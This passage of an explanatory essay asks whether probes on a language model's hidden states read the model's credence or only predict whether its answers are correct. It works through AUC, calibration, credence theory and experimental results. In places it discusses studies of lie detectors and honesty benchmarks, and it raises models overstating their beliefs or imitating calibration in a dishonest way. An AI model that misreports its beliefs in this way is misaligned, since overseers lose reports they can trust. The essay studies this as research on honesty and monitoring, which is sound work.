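# Do confidence probes read a language model's credence or only predict its accuracy?

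## What a confidence probe is and what its output could mean

A confidence probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly. It takes as input the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Engineers want this estimate because language models produce false answers as fluently as true ones, and the certainty a model expresses in words is often a poor guide to its accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the probe's output also measures how strongly the model believes its answer. If it does, those who study honesty in AI could use it to check what the model says against what it believes.

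The idea dates back to at least 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a language model an extra output and trained it to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". Many later studies leave the model unchanged and train only a separate classifier on its internal activations.

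### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a model of 2.6 billion parameters that Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied, the list has 2,048 entries. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describe the work of a layer as addition:

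h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, which in most current models can only be earlier ones. The MLP part, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The running total h for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers computes 640 hidden states for a question of 20 tokens.

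Whoever builds a probe has to choose a layer and a token position, and the position limits what the probe can pick up. At the last token of the question, the hidden state can carry information about the whole question, but the model has not yet written any answer. At the last token of the answer, it can also carry information about what the model wrote. At positions in between, the model may have already stated its conclusion. Kirin first cut each answer just before the line that gives the final answer, then found that 871 of 1,557 answers to a set of logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe at that position may be picking up whether an answer already written is correct, when its builder thinks it is predicting whether a later one will be.

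### Building a correctness probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a method that most studies share in outline. They asked trivia questions of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model always picked the most probable token, so its answer to each question was fixed. They marked each answer 1 or 0 against a reference answer, counting "I don't know" as 0. For each question, they recorded the hidden state at the last token, before the model wrote anything. They used 10,000 questions to find the layer at which right and wrong answers separated best. They then split the remaining questions into five parts, training the probe on four and testing it on the fifth, in rotation.

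The classifier itself is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the result, p, is the decoded confidence. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for hidden states that go with right answers and low for the others. The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and p is higher for states further along it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler method. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones and scored each new state by its position along that difference, which ranks questions but does not yield a probability.

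The classifier must be tested on held-out questions, because with thousands of weights it can fit its training examples by accident. If a study samples several answers to each question, all the answers to the same question must be on the same side of the split. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had related examples on both sides, and that this inflated its results.

The label in this procedure records whether the answer was right, not how confident the model was. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls a probe with exactly this label a "confidence probe", as others do, but "correctness probe" describes the training more accurately. Treating the probe's output as a confidence is an interpretation that needs an argument.

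### AUC, calibration and credence

The AUC is one of two measures of how well decoded confidence matches the facts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

A probe is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right, and likewise for its other scores. Rescaling the scores after training can often fix poor calibration, which is one reason not to infer much from a probe's calibration.

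A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, which can guide what the agent does. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain takes an umbrella if she minds getting wet. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that researchers who ascribe credences to language models generally mean it literally. They mean that the model has a state which, together with what it wants, causes and explains its behaviour. AUC and calibration measure how a number relates to the truth of answers, but not how it relates to behaviour.

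### A probe with only the type of question to go on

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and gets 450 right (90%), then answers 500 hard ones and gets 150 right (30%). Suppose also that a probe uses a direction in the model's hidden states that encodes only whether a question is easy or hard. It outputs 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one.

This probe is perfectly calibrated. Of the 500 answers to which it gives 0.9, exactly 90% are right, and of the 500 to which it gives 0.3, exactly 30%. For the AUC, pair each of the 600 right answers with each of the 400 wrong ones, which makes 240,000 pairs:

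| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Higher score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | hard | 450 × 350 = 157,500 | right answer | 157,500 |
| easy | easy | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | tie | 11,250 |
| hard | hard | 150 × 350 = 52,500 | tie | 26,250 |
| hard | easy | 150 × 50 = 7,500 | wrong answer | 0 |
| **All** | | **240,000** | | **195,000** |

The AUC is 195,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.81. But the probe gives the 50 wrong answers to easy questions the same 0.9 as the 450 right ones, so the AUC among the easy questions alone is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 among the hard ones. A reader who saw only the overall AUC and a perfect calibration curve in an abstract might well miss this and conclude that the model represents whether each answer is right.

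Forecasters have a standard way to measure these properties separately, which is to split the Brier score, a forecast's average squared distance from the outcome. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how they split it into calibration error, sorting power and the unpredictability of the task. With 60% of answers right overall, the unpredictability here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both outputs are 0.3 away from the overall rate, so the sorting power is 0.3² = 0.09. Calibration error is zero, so the Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. A probe that outputs 0.6 for every question also has zero calibration error, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5.

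The easy/hard probe can incur "grouping loss", the error that arises when cases with different true probabilities share one score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux study this error in *Beyond calibration* (2022). Suppose the model is certain to get 400 of the easy questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its average accuracy on the easy questions is still 90%, but the probe's output of 0.9 is wrong for every one of them. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to text-generating models, whose scores can also be right on average but far off for particular kinds of question.

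### Three readings of decoded confidence

Decoded confidence that tracks accuracy could be any of the following:

- (a) It reads a credence the model holds.
- (b) It predicts accuracy from correlates, such as the difficulty of the question, which the model need not treat as confidence.
- (c) It reads some other internal variable, such as the model's endorsement of an answer or its readiness to commit to it.

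Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues lean towards reading (a), the credence reading. Some of their models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer, and those questions scored at the low end of the probe's scale, below the questions the models attempted and got wrong. They infer that the direction could also be a confidence direction, with the model declining only when its confidence is very low. That is a reasonable guess, but the same pattern would appear if very hard questions independently caused both low scores and refusals.

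Kirin illustrates reading (b) with a teacher who predicts that a student will fail every hard problem. The teacher can do well without looking at how the student works. A probe could likewise rely on many cues. Subhnil and colleagues list problem difficulty, the length of the model's reasoning and the form of the answer as predictors of correctness in their data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a cruder cue. If a test mixes easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a correctness probe can succeed by detecting from the hidden state that a question mentions 2025, and so that the answer is probably wrong.

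A hidden state can contain information of this kind without the model using it. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise distinguishes information a probe can decode from information the network can exploit. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a possible example. Probes could decode problem difficulty at every layer, and the readings from four models ranked problems almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.926 or more. But shifting one model's hidden states along the difficulty direction changed the probe's readings at later layers without changing the length of the model's reasoning. This is one null result on one behaviour, so the model could still use difficulty elsewhere or keep a second copy of it.

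A probe whose output tracks difficulty may still be reading a credence. A student may hold a credence of 0.3 in her answer because the problem looked hard, and a model could do the same. In the worked example, the outputs 0.9 and 0.3 might be the model's own coarse credences, or they might only reflect how hard the questions are, which the model never turns into an attitude towards its answers. The AUC and calibration are the same in both cases, so separating them requires testing how the model uses the information the probe reads.

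According to reading (c), the probe has found something the model computes about its answer, but it is not a degree of belief. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, observes that correct answers are usually also answers the model would approve if asked, so a probe trained on correctness may have learned approval instead. In one of Lu's examples, a model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then, asked whether this is correct, puts a probability of 0.86 on "Yes". A probe should score that answer low if it detects truth and high if it detects approval.

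Endorsement sounds close to belief, and it may be the hardest alternative to distinguish from credence. One reason to keep them separate is that endorsement can be a yes-or-no verdict, so it need not come in degrees. Another is that Lu cites earlier work that found a single dimension shared by subjective evaluation and assent to factual claims, which would make the signal general approval with no special tie to truth. Keeling and Street raise a similar theoretical worry that a probe could predict truth from a model's desires if those happened to correlate with it.

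A confidence probe might read the model's readiness to commit to an answer, a possibility that comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, and only later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. He argues that the stated confidence is best understood as an index of the model's disposition to stand behind its answer. This disposition can differ from credence. A quiz contestant who loses nothing by guessing will commit to an answer she thinks is probably wrong, and a doctor may withhold a diagnosis she thinks is probably right. Kumaran mainly studies confidence expressed in words, so his result makes readiness to commit a plausible candidate for what correctness probes decode, but doesn't show that they decode it.

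In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on first answers, froze it, and tracked its output through a conversation. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the output rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, so it tracked the persistence of an answer more than its truth. Results on a second model partly supported this pattern, but on four others it did not hold up on held-out questions.

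### Why honesty research depends on the choice

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes honesty, which is whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from accuracy, which is whether its beliefs match the truth. MASK elicits the model's beliefs by prompting it in a neutral setting, without pressure to deceive. A probe that read credences would be another way to measure those beliefs, without relying on what the model says.

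A model might say it is certain of an answer when the decoded confidence is 0.3. On reading (a), the model is overstating what it believes, which gives grounds for a charge of dishonesty. On reading (b), the 0.3 is a forecast that answers to questions like this one are usually wrong. The model's certainty is then misplaced, but it has no contrary belief to misreport. On reading (c), the model's words may clash with a low readiness to commit, which is a different fault from misreporting a belief.

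Confusing these cases can lead us to treat an honest mistake as a lie. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who wrongly believes there has been a bribe, discounts an accurate report from his linesmen and disallows a valid goal. His call is wrong but honest. A correctness probe, trained on whether his calls were right, might learn to give low scores in matches where he makes mistakes. It would be unfair to him to read those scores as signs of private doubt.

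One might try to study honesty without credences. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes that a model's expressions of uncertainty should match its intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give conflicting answers to the same question, which can be measured by repeated sampling. But Keeling and Street point out that the spread of answers depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. They suggest that the settings closest to training may avoid this distortion, but add that nobody has yet explained why the spread should reveal a credence even then. Matching a model's words to the spread makes its hedging more informative, but without that explanation it isn't a test of sincerity.

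Calibration cannot show that a probe reads credence either. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who warned that calibration "is compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty", since a model could imitate a calibrated person. Some uses don't require a probe to read credence. A hospital that wants to send doubtful answers to a human for checking needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones on the hospital's own questions, and a probe that had learned only to recognise hard questions could still partly meet that need.

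## What a decoded value must do to count as the model's credence

The case for reading a correctness probe's output as a credence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe can decode a number from the model's hidden states.
2. That number tracks the accuracy of the model's answers.
3. Therefore, the model holds that number as its degree of belief in its answer.

Decoding studies can establish both premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The probe that detected only whether a question was easy or hard satisfies both premises, whatever the model does with its information about difficulty.

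### What the argument leaves out

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle expects a price to rise, she predicts a fall. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he still buys stocks according to his own. Training penalises only the probe, not the model, for bad probabilities, so the probe turns whatever information the hidden state contains into the number that forecasts best.

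Training a probe to predict correctness can distort a credence even when the probe has found one. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of a batch of answers but gets only 70% of them right. A correctness probe that detects this credence will learn to output 0.7. If a user tells the model to answer only when it is at least 80% sure, the model will answer, though a credence of 0.7 would have led it to decline. Treating the probe's output as the model's credence therefore requires the further assumption that the two are on the same scale, which the probe's good calibration does not support.

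The state must also come in degrees. Keeling and Street point out that a model could represent truth in a belief-like way without assigning a quantity to each proposition. A probe's output wouldn't reveal this either. If the model had only an internal yes-or-no flag, and 85% of the answers flagged "yes" and 20% of those flagged "no" were right, a logistic regression on that flag would output 0.85 and 0.2, which are success rates the probe has learned rather than the model's degrees of confidence.

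### Information, use and the possibility of error

The largest gap is between information in the hidden state and information the model uses. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

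Carrying information is a weak condition. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, smoke carries information about fire and mumps about measles. Harding measures it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In the easy/hard example, 60% of answers are right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.971 bits. Learning whether the question was easy or hard reduces this to 0.675 bits on average. The hidden state therefore carries at least 0.296 bits of information about correctness, so the difficulty probe meets the information criterion.

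To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would edit the hidden state so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give about the same output as before. The model's performance should then get worse "in an expected way". For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should move both towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something other than that information.

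Removing a confidence signal should likewise make the model worse at choosing when to hedge or decline. This is harder to test than the same claim about grammar, because correctness correlates with difficulty, answer length and many other properties. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated, there may be no fact about which one the pattern represents.

A pattern that carries no information about a property doesn't represent it, so it can't misrepresent it either. A pattern misrepresents a property when it generally carries that information but, on a particular input, leads the rest of the network to treat the input as something it isn't. Harding's test for this is to correct the pattern and see whether the output improves.

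Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion is needed. *Representation in large language models* rejects it, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success on a particular task, so inaccuracy alone doesn't explain failure. The criterion is still a useful reminder for work on confidence probes, because researchers train these probes towards the truth and count every departure from it as an error, even though a credence in a false answer can be 0.9.

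### Four requirements for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements specifically for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a representation meets these requirements, the more helpful it is to call that representation a belief.

**Accuracy.** The decoded values should be accurate on questions whose answers the model ought to know. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein measure this with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting her real credence. They require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success, which is possible only if many of those beliefs are true. They don't require it on every subject, just as someone interpreting an unknown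 language would start with sentences about rain rather than monetary policy.

A value is hard to classify when the model uses it but it is badly calibrated. Suppose a model declines to answer whenever an internal value falls below 0.8, but only 60% of the answers it gives when the value is 0.9 are right. We would call a person like this overconfident but still say she has credences. Poor calibration on hard questions shouldn't disqualify the model's value either. The accuracy requirement makes more sense as a way to exclude values that bear little relation to truth even on easy questions.

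A probe can also easily be accurate for the wrong reason. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA 30b. At the last layer, accuracy was 83% on scientific facts but 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53%. The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences.

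The decoded values should be **coherent**, meaning that they roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" gets 0.7, its denial should get about 0.3. Humans aren't perfectly coherent, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence.

Many properties other than truth are coherent in this sense. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that trains a probe without truth labels. It requires only that the probe's values for a statement and its negation add up to about 1 and lie far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method, one probe met this requirement almost perfectly by giving affirmative sentences 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01, but it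 classified only 57% of statements correctly. They add that such a probe could at best find yes-or-no beliefs, because the training pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1.

**Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work across subjects. A model might track truth in geography along one direction and in arithmetic along another, so that a probe trained on cities fails on sums. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which better decoding methods might make easier to meet. A failure to transfer therefore counts more against the probe than against the model having credences. Successful transfer rules out some subject-specific cues, but a probe that reads a general signal of difficulty could also transfer.

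The model must **use** the representation in a role appropriate to belief. In one of their examples, it is raining and the model recommends an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, to someone who wants to stay dry. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation guided its choice.

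This requirement excludes a value that predicts correctness very well but never affects what the model does. Such a value is useful to us, like the forecasts based on the uncle's advice, but it isn't the model's credence.

It is harder to classify a value that the model uses for something else. For example, a signal of difficulty might make the model reason for longer, and longer reasoning might be associated with lower accuracy. But a person can expect a calculation to be long and still be sure of the result. Beliefs combine with goals to guide many kinds of action. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, while producing very different text. A value's effect on a single behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it represents a belief.

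A working correctness probe already meets much of the accuracy requirement because its builders trained it to. Meeting the use requirement would be much stronger evidence that the probe reads the model's credence, and the training doesn't ensure that it will.

### Credence in a proposition and in one's own correctness

Even a value that the model uses as a belief may be a belief about the model's own performance rather than about the subject of the question. A person with a credence of 0.1 that Sydney is the capital of Australia might answer "no" when asked whether it is, and have a credence of 0.9 that her answer is right. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, a theoretical paper on human confidence, define confidence as the second of these, the probability that one's choice was correct.

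An agent's credence that its answer is right matches its credence in a proposition when the agent knows which answer it gave and takes that answer to be right exactly when the proposition is true. For example, a model that has answered "Canberra" should be as confident in its answer as it is that Canberra is the capital.

Before the model answers, its credence in an answer can differ from its expected chance of being right. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in Canberra and 0.4 in Sydney. If it always gives the answer it finds more probable, its expected chance of being right is 0.6. If it picks answers at random in proportion to its credences, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A probe at the last token of the question, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues placed theirs, can read at most a forecast of whether the model will be right.

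A forecast of whether the model will answer correctly need not involve a credence in any particular answer. People can be sure that they know a colleague's name before they recall it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) makes the similar point that a model that can assess whether it will answer correctly doesn't necessarily know which answer it will give.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) studies models trained to predict their own accuracy and distinguishes two possible sources for such a prediction. The first-person source is how concentrated the model's beliefs are on one option. The third-person source is knowledge of how well the model does on questions of this kind. Someone with a poor record in chemistry might give her answer a 0.3 chance of being right because of that record alone. If she is rational, she will also become less sure of the chemical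 claim itself. A model might predict low accuracy without becoming less sure of the claim, and might go on to use the claim as if it were settled.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw ask how a person could compute confidence in a choice. In their basic example, something on a screen moves left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The viewer receives internal evidence X, which equals d plus random noise, and chooses "right" if X is above zero.

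On a first-order account, the evidence behind the choice also determines the confidence. If the two directions are equally likely in advance and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives the confidence in a choice of "right" as

z = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X))

Evidence of 0.2 gives a confidence of 0.60, and evidence of 1 gives 0.88. The viewer chooses "right" only when X is positive, so z cannot fall below 0.5. She can be unsure of her choice but can never think it was probably wrong.

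People do notice their own mistakes, so Fleming and Daw consider richer accounts. In one, more evidence can arrive after the choice. If the viewer chooses "right" on evidence of 0.2 and then receives a second sample of −1.2, the total is −1.0 and her confidence falls to 0.12.

On a second-order account, she evaluates her choice using evidence that is related to the evidence behind it but partly separate. She also treats the fact that she chose "right" as evidence, much as she would if she were judging another person's choice. In one simulation, the separate evidence was perfectly balanced, but confidence was still about 0.7 because the evaluator knew that the chooser was usually correct. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* supports this part of the theory. In two experiments, people's confidence judgements became more informative about their accuracy when they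 could draw on their own response.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, apply the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, a model's stated confidence is a readout of the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. On a second-order account, it comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) adds that when a model always picks the most probable option, its first-order confidence is by definition highest for the answer it gave, so it cannot use that confidence to detect an error.

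First-order confidence has a floor of 0.5 only when there are two options. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three options, its first-order confidence is 0.4, but it still ranks its own answer first. Low confidence alone therefore doesn't show a second-order evaluation. A model rating another answer above the one it has just given would be better evidence.

Either kind of confidence could be a credence, but we can't simply treat output probabilities as credences. Keeling and Street object that output probabilities attach to tokens, while credences attach to propositions. Adding up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "sure" solves part of the problem, but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Output probabilities also change when the same question is reworded.

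The distinction affects where to place a probe and what to expect from it. A first-order credence could be readable before the model answers, and may add little information beyond the output probabilities. A second-order evaluation can appear only after the model has settled on an answer, and it could mark that answer as wrong. A probe that misses confident errors may still be reading a first-order credence because, as *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* points out, a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

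### Whether predicting behaviour is enough

One might object that the model's internal workings don't matter. If treating 0.7 as the model's credence helps us predict what the model does, we have the same grounds for attributing that credence as we have with people. Economists who follow Leonard Savage derive a person's credences from her choices, without examining her brain. If her preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of credences represents her as maximising expected utility. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts belief requires no inner representation.

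They reply that we can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true and see which bet she takes, but a model cannot receive the dollar and may not have preferences. They add that we can, however, inspect and edit a model's hidden states. Their point about bets is weaker now, because models carry out long tasks as agents, and *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests them with a game in which they can delegate a question instead of answering it.

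Keeling and Street's more lasting reply is that researchers attribute credences to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour, and a quantity we derive from the model's choices can't also cause those choices.

The objection also supports correctness probes less than it seems to. If credences are whatever best fits the model's choices, a probe should fit those choices too, but researchers train correctness probes to predict whether answers are true. Suppose a model stakes as much on its false answers as on its true ones. On the behavioural view, it has the same credence in both, so a probe that assigns more confidence to the true answers is wrong about the model's credences. Someone who takes this view can ignore inner causes, but still has to compare decoded confidence with what the model does.

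### Observable tests

If a decoded confidence value is a model's credence, it should be specific to that model. When only one of two models met the answer to a question in training, their credences should differ. A self-probe, which uses the model's own hidden states, should therefore predict its correctness better than an external probe, which uses another model's, especially on questions where one model succeeds and the other fails. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, apply the same logic to the confidence models state, testing whether two models that differ in confidence also differ in performance. Neither an advantage for the self-probe nor the lack of one would be decisive, because models trained on similar text may share many credences, and a model's hidden states may contain traces of its particular weaknesses that it doesn't treat as doubt.

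A probe that reads a model's credence must also give a high value to a false answer when the model is confident in it. If a model sometimes acts with full confidence on false answers, a probe that separates true from false answers with an AUC of 1 can't be reading the confidence the model acts on.

This test requires independent evidence of what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 specially trained models whose hidden beliefs he could check in their written reasoning. Role-play also makes it unclear whose belief a probe reads, since the probe might follow the character's view or the truth. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist.

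Changing the decoded value should change what the model does. If researchers edit the hidden state to lower the value, the model should decline to answer more often when wrong answers are heavily penalised, hedge more, and give up its answer more readily when challenged. These effects should occur together, because a single credence can guide all of these decisions. An edit that only makes the model write "I don't know" more often may have triggered a general tendency to refuse. Random edits of the same size provide a comparison, since any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

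Finally, the value should respond to evidence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe how it should change when a prompt gives a premise before a claim. The premise "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the value for "The children are wet", and a premise that contradicts the claim should lower it. An unrelated premise or a string of random characters should leave it about the same.

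Levinstein and Herrmann suggest using chance set-ups, where the right credence is a known number between 0 and 1. If an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, the credence that a random draw will be purple should be 0.4. If we add to the prompt that someone has drawn a purple ball and kept it, the credence for the next draw should fall to 3/9, or about 0.33. There is no reason to expect either number from a probe that detects only how hard the question is.

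A model's response to evidence is harder to score when the evidence conflicts with what the model already believes. If a prompt includes the claim that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect, the model could accept this for the sake of the exercise or rely on what it learned in training. Schouten and colleagues score these two policies separately, because a model whose credences respond to the premise cannot fully satisfy both.

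## How well hidden states predict whether an answer will be correct

Probes can predict from a model's hidden states whether its answers are right, usually with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95 on questions like those they were trained on. The AUC depends heavily on whether the probe reads the hidden state before or after the model answers.

A probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers gives the same score to every answer the model might write, so only a probe that reads it afterwards can score two answers to the same question differently.

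If the model picks its words partly at random, even an ideal forecast made before the answer has a limited AUC. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and a 40% chance on each of 100 others, and a probe outputs exactly these chances. With one answer per question, we expect 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and comparing each right answer with each wrong one gives an AUC of about 0.71. A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer could in principle reach 1. This limit disappears if the model always picks its most probable token, because the question then determines the answer. But much of the computation that produces the answer may still happen after the probe has read the hidden state.

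### Predictions made before the answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict what share were right. On new trivia questions, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, separated questions it usually got right from the rest with an AUC of 0.86. Because the training adjusted the whole model, the model may have learned to estimate its accuracy during training rather than doing so already.

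The share of right answers is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Owain Evans gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that named numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left their six models unchanged and predicted correctness using a direction in the hidden states, the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers. The best layer was about halfway through three of the models and later in the others, including layer 76 of 80 in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. They then applied the direction learned from trivia to five other sets of questions without retraining it.

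They compared it with two baselines. The first was a classifier trained on trivia questions to predict which ones the model under study would get right. Its only input was a numerical summary of the question's text, computed without using that model. The second was verbal confidence, where they asked each model for the percentage chance that it would answer correctly. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

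| Questions | Direction from trivia | Question text only | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

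On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so the trivia scores alone give little reason to think the probe reads anything particular to the model. On new kinds of question (birth years, cities, arithmetic and medals), the direction beat the text-only classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. It also beat verbal confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons overall, although Llama 3.3 70B's verbal confidence predicted accuracy better on arithmetic.

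The trivia direction failed on the word problems from the GSM8K dataset, classifying only about 50% of cases correctly. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% correctly, so the hidden states did contain some information about success on these problems, but along a different direction. The example answers in the prompt gave only the final number, and the models got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. Since the trivia direction worked on simple sums, its failure on GSM8K probably has more to do with the several steps of reasoning than with numbers.

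The "I don't know" replies, which scored lowest of all, are weaker evidence of confidence than they seem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, so they were included in the average for wrong answers. If the model's hidden states before a refusal share a distinctive feature, the direction will partly reflect that feature.

The birth-year questions with extreme scores are just as ambiguous. Among Mistral 7B's right answers, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those about the actors Jim Carter and David Keith scored lowest. The question about A. A. Milne also scored very high, although the model put his birth ten years too late. A confident person might make the same mistake about a famous author, but a probe that had only learned to detect fame would give the same scores.

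On other tasks too, probes can predict correctness before the model answers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 for predicting from the hidden state at the prompt's last token whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. Kirin read hidden states 48 tokens into a model's reasoning and kept only the cases where the model had not yet stated a conclusion. His probe reached 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. But only 45 of these 412 answers were wrong, and a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

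### Predictions made after the answer

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied statements rather than answers. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" had a false version that gave the number as 34. They trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, the network classified 71% of sentences correctly for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When they gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, it was right about 54% of the time.

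Azaria and Mitchell hoped that testing on a new topic would force the classifier to extract what the model believes. But they labeled each sentence by whether it was true, and the model hadn't written or endorsed most of the sentences.

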